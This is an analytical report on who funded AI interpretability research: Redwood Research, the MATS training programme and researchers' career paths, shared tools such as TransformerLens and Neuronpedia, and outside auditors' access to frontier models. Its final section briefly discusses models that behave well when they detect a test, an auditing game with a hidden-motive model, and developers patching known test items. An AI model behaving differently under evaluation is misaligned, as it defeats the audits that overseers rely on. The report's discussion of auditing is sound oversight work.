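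Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed with the criticism that Redwood was producing research too slowly. He thought its biggest mistake was growing too fast, which two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about several times. But he disagreed about which work mattered most, and considered causal scrubbing substantially more important than the circuit paper. Shlegeris later judged the impact of causal scrubbing to be fairly low, at least outside Redwood.

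Steinhardt argued that the critics' approach would make almost any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years. He thought Redwood had chosen interesting problems but had been too slow to notice when its methods weren't working. This seems a fair defence of funding Redwood in 2021, but it is a weaker one of giving it another $10.7 million a year later, before either of its main interpretability results was public.

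It is harder to tell whether Redwood's money could have done more elsewhere. Nanda doubted that Open Philanthropy would have spent the money on other groups, because the funder had plenty of money and too few people to assess grants. But Redwood also took up grantmakers' time, and one grantmaker admitted being slow to contact academics whom Steinhardt had recommended. Funding Redwood may therefore have delayed some smaller grants to those academics, and the research they would have done with them.

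Redwood's experience shows how a grant can keep influencing a field after the recipient has left it, through a benchmark, a method and the people it trained. But it is a poor guide to what donors get for their money on average. Open Philanthropy's grants labelled as interpretability averaged about $670,000, and many went to established university groups that didn't need to build an organisation. Some of those groups may have achieved much more per dollar than Redwood, and others may have produced nothing anyone used.

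## Career histories: did philanthropy create the field companies hired from?

Several of Redwood Research's interpretability researchers later joined frontier labs, and many other people have moved from donor-funded work to companies. If donor-funded work trained the people companies later hired, a grant could matter a great deal even when the research it paid for produced nothing useful.

### The case for seeding

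In 2021 and 2022 very few companies employed anyone to do mechanistic interpretability, and few universities taught it. A newcomer needed months of income before producing work an employer would pay for. Donors provided that income through individual grants, postdoctoral positions and training programmes such as MATS. When labs expanded and investors began backing startups, these companies could hire people who already knew the methods. Without those people, company teams might have grown more slowly, or hired mostly machine learning researchers who cared less about safety.

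Companies also had a reason to leave the training to someone else, because a person they trained could take the skills to a competitor, which would be a loss for the company but not for a donor.

The argument is stronger if labs are short of people rather than money. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS, described hiring managers who had funding and vacancies but found very few applicants good enough. He also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. If so, a much smaller sum spent on training might add a researcher where another $1 million in a lab's budget might not. But neither Kidd nor his interviewer is neutral, since Kidd runs MATS and the interviewer had donated to it and recommended it for grants from the Survival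 and Flourishing Fund.

### From a grant to a lab

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, received $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent research. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), he first worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, then did independent research and wrote materials for newcomers, and was due to join DeepMind in about February 2023. The grant didn't bring him into the field, because Anthropic had already trained him. Its main effect was probably to help him work in public between two company jobs.

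That interval may still have been worth far more than $70,000, since Nanda went on to train many other people. Interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were by then working at frontier AI companies. Nanda does most of this mentoring through MATS, so DeepMind has paid for much of his time while donors have paid for the programme. He also chooses projects for donors to fund. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists $19,200 for a MATS project and $10,000 for Transluce among the grants he has directed.

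Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck. He entered a tiny field just as interest in it was growing, so he soon became one of its most experienced people. He took over the DeepMind team because its lead stepped down a few months after he arrived. If he is right, another capable person who started at the same time might have ended up in a similar role.

Sam Marks is a better example of seeding. He writes in *Samuel Marks* that he completed a Harvard doctorate in pure mathematics in May 2023. While still a student, he had joined MATS's summer 2022 programme. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* dates the $116,072 grant for his postdoctoral position with David Bau to September 2023. By March 2025 he was at Anthropic and the first author of its auditing game paper. He now leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*.

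Donors supported Marks twice while he was moving into interpretability, by funding a programme he attended and a job he held, and Anthropic hired him within about 18 months of the second grant. He might have made the move without them, since a Harvard mathematician has plenty of options, but no company had trained him in the field first.

Alex Tamkin's case is weaker. FAR AI's profile, *Alex Tamkin*, describes him as an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow during his computer science doctorate at Stanford and now a research scientist at Anthropic. The fellowship supported someone already at a leading university with an established adviser, Noah Goodman. Open Philanthropy also made two grants to FAR AI, worth $150,000 together, for work with him, which probably affected what he studied more than whether he became a researcher. One result of that work was a way to build networks whose activations are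 easier to read.

Arthur Conmy had already co-written Redwood's paper on how GPT-2 small chooses a name when he received $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of work with Nanda. According to ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy*, the grantmakers were particularly impressed by his earlier research. Conmy later joined DeepMind. The grant paid for more research by someone who had shown he could do it, so it is poor evidence that donors created a researcher, unless one credits Redwood's grants with his earlier training.

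Hoagy Cunningham, Nina Panickssery and Fabien Roger also did donor-funded work before joining Anthropic. These cases show that people can move from grants to labs, but not how often they do. These researchers are well known because they succeeded, and nobody publishes a list of grantees who left the field.

### The companies' own researchers

Much of the field's senior staff learned interpretability inside companies. Olah developed his approach at Google Brain, continued it at OpenAI and took it to Anthropic, where Nanda learned from him. Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He worked at the company from 2019 to late 2023 (MATS, *Thomas McGrath*), so he joined before MATS existed.

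McGrath then co-founded Goodfire with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had both worked at RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. None of the three obviously owes his career to safety grants. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from large technology companies. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the Circuits articles, came from OpenAI. Lee Sharkey, also now at Goodfire, took a more mixed route through Conjecture and Apollo Research.

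Governments paid to train some of the others. Trenton Bricken, first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, wrote a Harvard thesis on sparse representations in biological and artificial networks. According to the MATS page *Trenton Bricken*, a US National Science Foundation fellowship supported the thesis. Anthropic could therefore hire someone with almost exactly the right background without relying on AI safety donors.

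Companies also supply much of the teaching in donor-funded programmes. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire. ARENA, a grant-funded course in London, had three guest speakers during its interpretability week in January 2026. All three, Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall, came from DeepMind, and the last two had worked with Nanda through MATS. If experienced mentors are the scarcest part of training, labs deserve a good deal of the credit for these programmes. Labs also benefit, because their mentors see how possible recruits work before the labs hire them.

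Labs might have trained their own people if donors hadn't paid for training. Google Brain ran a paid residency for newcomers to machine learning in 2016, and the Anthropic Fellows Program now trains many safety researchers. But the Anthropic programme began only in early 2025, about three years after MATS's first cohort. Labs could have started sooner if they had found nobody to hire, but they probably wouldn't have trained as many people in 2022, when their teams were small.

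The biographies fit parts of both accounts. Companies trained many of the first leaders, and donors enlarged the group of people who could join them. The argument that philanthropy seeded the field would therefore be strongest for junior researchers between about 2022 and 2024, and fairly weak for the people who started the main company teams.

### The OpenAI grant and the Anthropic shares

Open Philanthropy might also claim some credit for Olah's team at OpenAI. In March 2017 it awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Olah arrived in 2018, and the first Circuits article appeared in March 2020, around the end of the grant, so some of the money may have paid for work that led to the article.

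But OpenAI probably didn't need the grant to employ a small interpretability team. It had other donors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. A better argument for the grant's importance is that it made OpenAI more attractive to people interested in safety, and so helped it recruit Olah. But he was already doing similar research at Google and could have continued there. Open Philanthropy can reasonably claim to have contributed to the organisation that produced Circuits, but there is little reason to think the work depended on its money.

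A funder that takes some credit for Circuits would also have to take some responsibility for everything else OpenAI did with general support. That includes making language models more capable, which a donor worried about advanced AI might consider harmful.

Anthropic's early funding is harder to classify because three of its investors were also donors to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune financed the FTX Future Fund, led a $580 million round in April 2022. Their investments helped pay for Anthropic's research on induction heads and superposition, so these donors may have mattered more as shareholders than through many of their grants.

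But they received shares in return, which became extremely valuable. One way to find the philanthropic part of such an investment is to ask what a purely commercial investor would have paid. If a donor pays $10 million for shares that nobody else would have bought for more than $8 million, the extra $2 million works like a gift. If other investors would have paid the full $10 million, the donor has replaced ordinary capital, though the company may still gain a more sympathetic shareholder. If nobody else would have invested at any price, the whole $10 million made a difference, even if it later earned a large profit.

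It isn't clear which of these describes Anthropic in 2021. The company had no product, and its emphasis on safety may have put off some investors. But its founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, which would have interested many others. Interpretability was part of the company from the start, since Olah was a co-founder. The investors may have helped Anthropic exist or grow faster, but they didn't have to persuade it to do this research.

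### Where alumni work

Surveys are less useful on this question than they seem, though they cover far more people than a few biographies. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and its survey in the third quarter of 2025 covered more cohorts. ARENA surveyed its participants on the last day of the course, before most of them could have changed jobs.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Employment |
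|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 49% working or interning on AI alignment or control; 29% doing alignment research independently |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 | Not given | 50% to over 80%, depending on cohort, at AI safety nonprofits or companies |
| ARENA, 2026 | 29 | 100% | 4 in hiring processes; 24 applying or planning to apply for full-time roles; 1 already working part-time |

None of these results shows how many people moved from interpretability training to interpretability jobs at frontier labs. The 2024 categories place a DeepMind safety researcher and a nonprofit researcher in the same group. When a reader asked for the share at labs, MATS replied that it was researching each person's employer separately because the survey was incomplete.

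The reported 78% is probably too high, because people who left the field have less reason to answer, but the size of the error can't be determined from the survey. A 46% response rate with 72 replies implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment research in some form. The true share was 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing such research, and 90% if all of them were.

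Kidd gave a more recent figure in his interview, saying that 80% of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though some of these were independent researchers living on grants. Elsewhere, MATS has limited the 80% to people who graduated before 2025, which makes more sense because recent fellows have had little time to find work. Both versions count grant-funded research the same as a lab job, but only lab jobs are evidence that companies hired from the pool of researchers donors had created.

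MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, among which it counts the nonprofits Apollo Research and Timaeus and the company Leap Labs. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". New organisations create jobs for other people, so a few cases like this could matter more than placing many alumni in existing jobs. But Apollo and Timaeus also relied on grants, so they are stronger evidence that donors built a nonprofit sector than that donors supplied companies with staff.

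When asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A CV or reference can help a lab notice someone who was already good enough, which may save both sides months of searching, but it doesn't add to the number of capable researchers as new skills do.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

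Training programmes and grantmakers try to choose people who will do well, so good careers afterwards are partly evidence of good selection. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows take jobs in AI safety, and 60 of them would have done so without the programme. The programme added only 20 of those 80 people to the field, though it also helped some of the other 60 get there sooner.

Fellows' own guesses give some idea of what they would have done without MATS. Of its summer 2023 scholars, who could choose more than one answer, 50% said they might have researched independently, 46% that they might have studied on their own and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, but 78% thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. These answers are compatible, since a person may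 have stayed in the field but written a different paper, or written the same one later.

Kidd's account of the most talented fellows also points to selection. He said the programme's main job with them was to get out of their way, and named Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn as one of them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, unless such people mainly needed an income, colleagues and a few months to work on an idea.

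Comparing applicants a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give better evidence. If a programme ranks its applicants and has 120 places, the people ranked 115th and 125th are probably almost equally able, but only one gets in. Across many such people, any difference in later careers between those accepted and those rejected is probably due to the programme. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used this approach in Texas, comparing applicants just above and just below universities' test-score cut-offs. Those narrowly admitted were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those narrowly rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

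MATS has much of the data it would need for this comparison. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for that summer's programme, with about 120 receiving offers and 63 placed on a waiting list. In earlier cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of the fellows. Chance therefore probably plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off, which makes the comparison fairer. Selection may still have an effect, because the ratings cover only people who had already got through a demanding process.

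One cohort would be too small, because comparing 63 people on each side of the line, with about half of them ending up in AI safety, would leave a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points. Four cohorts of that size would reduce it to about nine. Applicants also move between the groups. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so someone rejected one year may be a fellow the next. Other rejected applicants join a different programme, perhaps funded by the same donors.

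Even a clear difference could overstate what the field gained. If a fellow gets a job through a reference and a rejected applicant would otherwise have taken it, the comparison would count this as a success for MATS even though the lab employs the same number of people. This matters less if Kidd is right that labs leave jobs unfilled because they can't find good candidates. Kidd has also suggested that many rejected applicants should start a computer science doctorate or work at an ordinary technology company, because AI safety is too small to offer many alternatives. Researchers would therefore need to follow these applicants outside the field for several years to see whether they came back.

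No one appears to have published such a comparison for MATS, ARENA or Open Philanthropy's grants to individuals. It would be worth doing, mainly to find out whether funding another 50 trainees adds many researchers. It would be less informative about Nanda or Marks, who were probably never close to a cut-off, and whose influence is much of the reason the seeding argument is appealing.

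## Who built and paid for the shared tools and open models

Most interpretability researchers, whoever employs them, rely on software and models that other people built. A tool with hundreds of users can affect far more research than the size of its grant suggests, so usage may show influence that spending totals don't.

### Software for looking inside models

TransformerLens is a programming library that loads an open-weight language model, records its activations and lets a researcher change or remove them while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 after leaving Anthropic. He writes in its documentation that he tried independent research and "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He modelled the library's main features on Garcon, a tool Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. Anthropic had described Garcon publicly but had not released the software.

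Anthropic therefore paid for much of TransformerLens's design. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 grant for Nanda's independent research probably paid for some of the time he spent writing the library, though the grant description doesn't mention it. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library, which works with more than 9,000 models. Its documentation credits both but doesn't say who pays them.

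Somebody else would probably have written a library like TransformerLens eventually. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists three alternatives, NNSight, Pyvene and Penzai, whose papers date from 2024 and 2025. So TransformerLens may have given outsiders a good tool one or two years sooner, a much longer lead than the few weeks or months that grants gained for sparse autoencoders. The grant deserves only part of the credit, since Nanda might have written the library without it.

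SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders and studying ones that others have trained. Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024) wrote it, and Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain it, according to SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. Bloom was living on independent research funding in early 2024. The library now belongs to Decode Research, a small nonprofit project that also runs Neuronpedia. Decode's public donation page shows only one donor, Chanin, so the project must depend on larger funders.

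Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most and use it to steer a model, without writing code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in summer 2023 as a game in which players guessed what the neurons in GPT-2 small responded to. He built it with data and code that OpenAI had released. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, but Lin decided a reference site would help more researchers.

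Lin's early funding was precarious. Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for work that Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 commercially. Lin wrote in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that he had spent all his grants by 9 February 2024 and was paying for the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and wanted $250,000 to cover a year of taxes, servers, contractors and living costs. The Long-Term Future Fund then provided a year of funding, according to Neuronpedia's 2024 announcement.

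This is one of the stronger cases that a small grant was necessary, because the site had users but no income. But Lin had also applied to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, so a company might have paid if the fund hadn't.

The newest of these tools, circuit-tracer, builds attribution graphs for open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors, so Anthropic paid for most of the work. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). EleutherAI independently published a library for the same method within months, so a free version would have existed without Anthropic's release.

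### Pythia and Gemma Scope

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, and became a nonprofit in early 2023. That April, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained them all on the same public text in the same order, except that it removed near-duplicates for half the models. It also published 154 checkpoints for each model, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can use them to find when a circuit forms and what text the model had been trained on by then.

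Researchers from EleutherAI, several universities and companies including Stability AI, which provided the computing for training, built the Pythia models. AI safety donors had little to do with it. Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI funded Nora Belrose's research, not Pythia.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 ready-made autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and parts of a third. They released it because the cost of training a full set limited what researchers outside industry could attempt. The project took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. All ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Google paid for the work.

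Pythia's 16 models have about 49.5 billion parameters in total, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Each Pythia model trained on about as much text as GPT-3, so the whole suite took roughly 28% of GPT-3's computing. Explaining the Gemma models with autoencoders therefore took almost as much computing as training all of Pythia.

A donor could still have afforded the computing for Gemma Scope. It would cost about $300,000 on the type of chip that trained Pythia, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed. That is less than half of the $737,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Atticus Geiger's research group. It would have been harder to find ten people with experience of training at this scale, or storage for the 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations saved for the project.

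Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) was much larger than its predecessor. It covers every size of Gemma 3, and producing it required storing about 110 million gigabytes of data. Researchers elsewhere soon built on it, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

Decode Research also asked donors on Manifund to help make Google's first release easy to browse. The money would pay for the computing to make 40 million "dashboards", pages that summarise what each feature responds to. Nanda, who by then worked at DeepMind and had co-written the Gemma Scope paper, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it from the budget he controls on Manifund. Google could easily have paid for the computing itself. The grant may still have helped outside researchers, but it also subsidised a company's release on the advice of one of its employees.

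### How much people use them

| Tool or model | Evidence of use | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | About 2,000 stars | August 2025 |
| SAELens | 1,220 stars | February 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | 794 stars and 98 copies of its code | April 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Over 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia | August 2025 |
| EleutherAI's models, including Pythia | Over 100 million downloads | 2026 |

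A star is a bookmark on GitHub, the site where most programmers publish code. The star counts for TransformerLens and SAELens come from the tracking site SourcePulse, the latter from *SAELens by decoderesearch*. Neuronpedia's count comes from Ecosyste.ms and understates its use, because visitors to a website have no reason to bookmark its code.

The download figure, from EleutherAI, has the opposite problem. It covers older models that people used for many other purposes, and one researcher's program may download a model dozens of times. The number of graphs is better evidence, since someone had to type in a prompt to create each one. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, Neuronpedia had almost 5,000 graphs within weeks of the May 2025 release and over 7,000 by August. The pace therefore fell after the first few weeks.

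Published papers are more direct evidence that researchers depended on shared tools. The TransformerLens documentation lists research that used the library, including Nanda's study of modular addition, Arthur Conmy's automated search for circuits and work by Belrose at EleutherAI. These projects had different funders. Some of the researchers could have written the necessary code themselves, but that would have taken each group time and made it harder to check each other's results.

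### One experiment and its payers

An experiment by Hanna and colleagues shows how these tools and models are used together. They tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, works out the capital of the state containing Dallas in the same way as Anthropic's much larger model.

They loaded Gemma with a set of transcoders and used circuit-tracer to draw an attribution graph. They found a group of features for Texas by reading the passages that activated each feature. A second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, contained a group for California.

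To test whether these features affected the answer, they ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and raising the California ones to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the model's most likely answer, at 30%.

A student could repeat this on Google Colab, which offers free use of a processor. The parts would come from the following payers:

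| Part | Supplier | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | Google |
| Transcoders | Anthropic Fellows, or Gemma Scope | Anthropic or Google |
| Access to activations | TransformerLens | Probably Open Philanthropy in part |
| Method and code for the graph | Anthropic and its fellows | Anthropic |
| Online display of features | Neuronpedia | Donors, and more recently Anthropic |
| Processor | Google Colab | Google |
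| The student's time | A university | A public grant, a donor or the student |

Companies paid for nearly all the expensive work on shared tools and open models, while donors paid for cheaper tools that connect one company's method to another company's model. Those cheaper tools now have substitutes. Circuit-tracer can display graphs on a user's own computer, and it also works with NNSight, which comes from the government-funded National Deep Inference Fabric. Losing any one donor-funded tool today would be an inconvenience, but it would have been a bigger loss in 2023, when there were fewer alternatives.

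### Companies that need open models

Companies also depend on nonprofits. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's Olmo 3 models to study preference training. In this stage of training, developers show a model pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the model learns to answer more like the better ones. It is hard to predict everything a model will learn from hundreds of thousands of pairs.

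Preference training had made Olmo more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer helped with such a request and the rejected one did not. It then altered the training data and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains. The method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to test for, such as a greater willingness to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

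Goodfire needed more than open weights for this work. It needed the individual training examples, the checkpoints and the exact training recipe so that it could change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model. Ai2 releases all of these. Ai2's article is partly an advertisement for its own openness, but Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, gives the same reason for choosing Olmo.

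Goodfire had raised $207 million by then and could have trained a small model of its own, but it would have struggled to match a realistic model like Ai2's, with a public record of how it was made. Philanthropy, though not AI safety donors, deserves some credit for Ai2's model, because the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 as a nonprofit.

### Researchers who need companies' models

University and nonprofit researchers are much more dependent on companies. In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models, of which Google had made 18 and Alibaba 12. Only three came from nonprofits: two Olmo models and the smallest Pythia. These tools don't work on closed models, so outsiders can study only what developers choose to release.

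A company can't take back models people have already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones, and findings about old models may not apply to newer ones. So far, other companies have filled the gaps. The newest Meta model on Neuronpedia's list dates from December 2024, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google have all supplied later ones. Researchers would be in more trouble if several companies stopped at once, perhaps because of new laws or fears about misuse.

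Donors could fund replacements for companies' autoencoders more easily than for their models. Chanin, rather than Google, made Neuronpedia's autoencoders for Gemma 4. But training the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens of text took about 25 times as much computing as training the whole Pythia suite. A nonprofit can still train models of that size, as Ai2 has done, but few donors who fund interpretability have paid for anything similar.

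### Why donors might matter more for tools

Free software is a public good because one person's use doesn't reduce anyone else's and it's hard to exclude people who don't pay. If Neuronpedia saves each of 500 researchers $1,000 worth of time a year, it's worth $500,000 a year, twice the $250,000 Lin asked for. But no single researcher would pay $250,000 to save $1,000, and each can use the site without contributing. A donor who cares about the whole field has a reason to pay that individual users don't have.

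If Lin charged for access to Neuronpedia, as Goodfire does for its platform, many students and independent researchers would be shut out. Since March 2025, anyone has also been able to run a free copy of the site's code with its data.

Academic careers add to the problem because a researcher who publishes a new method gets a paper that helps with the next job, while one who spends the same months fixing bugs may get nothing. The requested citation for TransformerLens names Nanda and Bloom, so Meyer and Larson don't get citations for maintaining it.

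Companies have also given away interpretability tools. Google released both versions of Gemma Scope, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, and OpenAI and Alibaba have published autoencoders for their own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by April 2025 Goodfire had given away autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1. A year earlier, its co-founder Tom McGrath had been asking donors on Manifund for computing to train open autoencoders, starting with GPT-2 small and eventually reaching models of about 8 billion parameters. Investors' money allowed Goodfire to train autoencoders for the Llama model, which is almost nine times that size.

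Companies have their own reasons to release tools and open models. If outsiders study Gemma, Google learns about its own model without paying them, and a popular tool helps a lab recruit. Many company researchers also want the field to succeed. The argument that companies underfund public goods is therefore a poor guide to who pays for large one-off releases, where companies have given away more than donors could easily have bought.

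The argument is stronger for upkeep and for tools that cover rival companies' models. Gemma Scope covers only Gemma, and Alibaba's autoencoders cover only its Qwen models. Neuronpedia hosts both. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists eight updates between January and early November 2026, many of which added methods or models from different organisations. Somebody has to keep doing this work after a paper is published, and a lab has little reason to make a competitor's release easier to use.

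Companies have begun to share the cost of even Neuronpedia. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) lists three philanthropic funders and OpenAI's Superalignment team as main supporters, but not Anthropic. Anthropic's first joint project with the site, circuit-tracer, came out in May 2025, and the company now helps fund the site. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 grant therefore probably mattered more than another grant of the same size would today, because the labs now have their own reasons to keep Neuronpedia running.

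## Access to frontier models: what outside researchers could not study

Even with a grant, outside researchers cannot load the leading Claude, GPT or Gemini models into TransformerLens. For audits of particular commercial models, they seem to lack access more than money. That seems mostly untrue of research on how language models work in general.

### Levels of access

Researchers who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs have black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box access to the model's internals, and treat access to the developer's data, code and documents as a separate category. Interpretability needs a slightly finer division:

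| What researchers can see | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test behaviour and ask the model to explain itself, but no work on its internals |
| Raw reasoning | Check whether the steps a model writes before answering mention something its answer hides |
| Activations | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, and steer the model if they can also change the activations |
| Weights | Trace circuits, draw attribution graphs and train the model further |
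| Training checkpoints and data | Find out when a behaviour appeared and which examples caused it |

Outside testers have mostly had the kinds of access listed in the top rows of this table. OpenAI let some organisations read the raw reasoning of models such as GPT-5 for testing, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The evaluation nonprofit METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its results (METR, 2026). The labs that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further and shared their most capable internal models.

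A lab could allow deeper work without handing over its weights by letting researchers send code to its servers, which would run it on the private model and return a result, such as a probe's score. Casper and colleagues also describe having researchers develop their tests on a mock model before the lab runs them on the real one. Nobody has fully worked out how to do this securely, because some of the returned numbers could help an attacker reconstruct the weights.

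### The case against output-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that testing only a model's outputs is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible inputs to try. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two particular tokens appear next to each other. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a million random prompts with one pair each would have about a 0.04% chance of including the right one. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for failures. This is harder with text than with images, because a token can't change by a tiny amount, but the search still finds attacks that people would be unlikely to think of.

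Output tests can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place. Models' explanations of their decisions often don't match the process that produced those decisions. When an auditor finds a failure, the outputs give few clues to its cause. Developers may then train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying problem.

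Casper and colleagues illustrate what access to internals could add with the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Output tests can find cases of pandering but can't show that there are none. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. This would be good evidence, but auditors will rarely get it, because a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just said. The classifier would then succeed, but that wouldn't show whether the model uses that information.

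*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works with any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves. Casper's group wouldn't dispute most of this, so the two sides disagree mainly about which audits need deeper access. Outputs may be enough to check whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but they are much less reliable for auditing a model that behaves well when it detects a test.

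Anthropic's auditing game is some of the most direct evidence on the value of access, because the only team that failed could only talk to the model. But that team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. An AI agent that later played a version without the training data usually failed, even with Anthropic's newest interpretability method, so the data may have mattered more than the activations.

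The 2024 paper had three authors who also worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for labs and would benefit from deeper access. They therefore had a stake in how much access auditors get, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Why labs hold back

Labs object to deeper access mainly because information could leak. A competitor with a copy of a model's weights would have the product of an enormous investment, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. Training methods and data are trade secrets too. Labs have also argued that deeper access isn't needed. Google, for example, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

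Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the lab, so the weights never leave the building. Labs' own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

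Outsiders working inside a lab may see secrets unrelated to their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before working for a competitor. It also discusses two other concerns for labs, the staff time required and the possibility that an audit will uncover something embarrassing or illegal.

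Security is a strong reason to stop outside researchers from downloading a frontier model's weights, but a much weaker reason to stop them from studying the model in a supervised room. The risk of embarrassment to the lab is harder to deal with, because an audit that could never embarrass the lab would have little value.

### Which findings needed a closed model?

Many of the best-known interpretability results came from closed models, but the methods behind them usually worked on open ones too.

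| Finding | Closed model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin | Claude | Similar steps in at least two smaller models |
| One direction that largely controls refusal | Not needed | First shown on 13 models |
| Activation oracles | Tested on Claude | Tested in the same paper |
| Natural language autoencoders | Used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 | Also trained on open models |
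| Auditing game with a hidden motive | Anthropic's own model | Anthropic released an open version |
| Why an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian | Required | No substitute |
| How often Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a test | Required | No substitute |
| How well probes work in Gemini | Required | No substitute for tests on Gemini itself |

The last three findings are about particular products, and nobody can learn what Claude Opus 4.6 does by studying an open model such as Gemma. The other findings are about language models more generally, and outsiders could have made most of them on open models if they had had the idea, the staff and the computing power.

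The best open-weight models now trail the best released closed models by some months. For interpretability, the practical gap is larger, because outside researchers often work on models far smaller than the best open ones, and tools such as circuit-tracer don't support the largest open models. Here outsiders lack money more than access, since extending the tools to those models would mainly take engineers and computing, which a donor or a public computing programme could provide.

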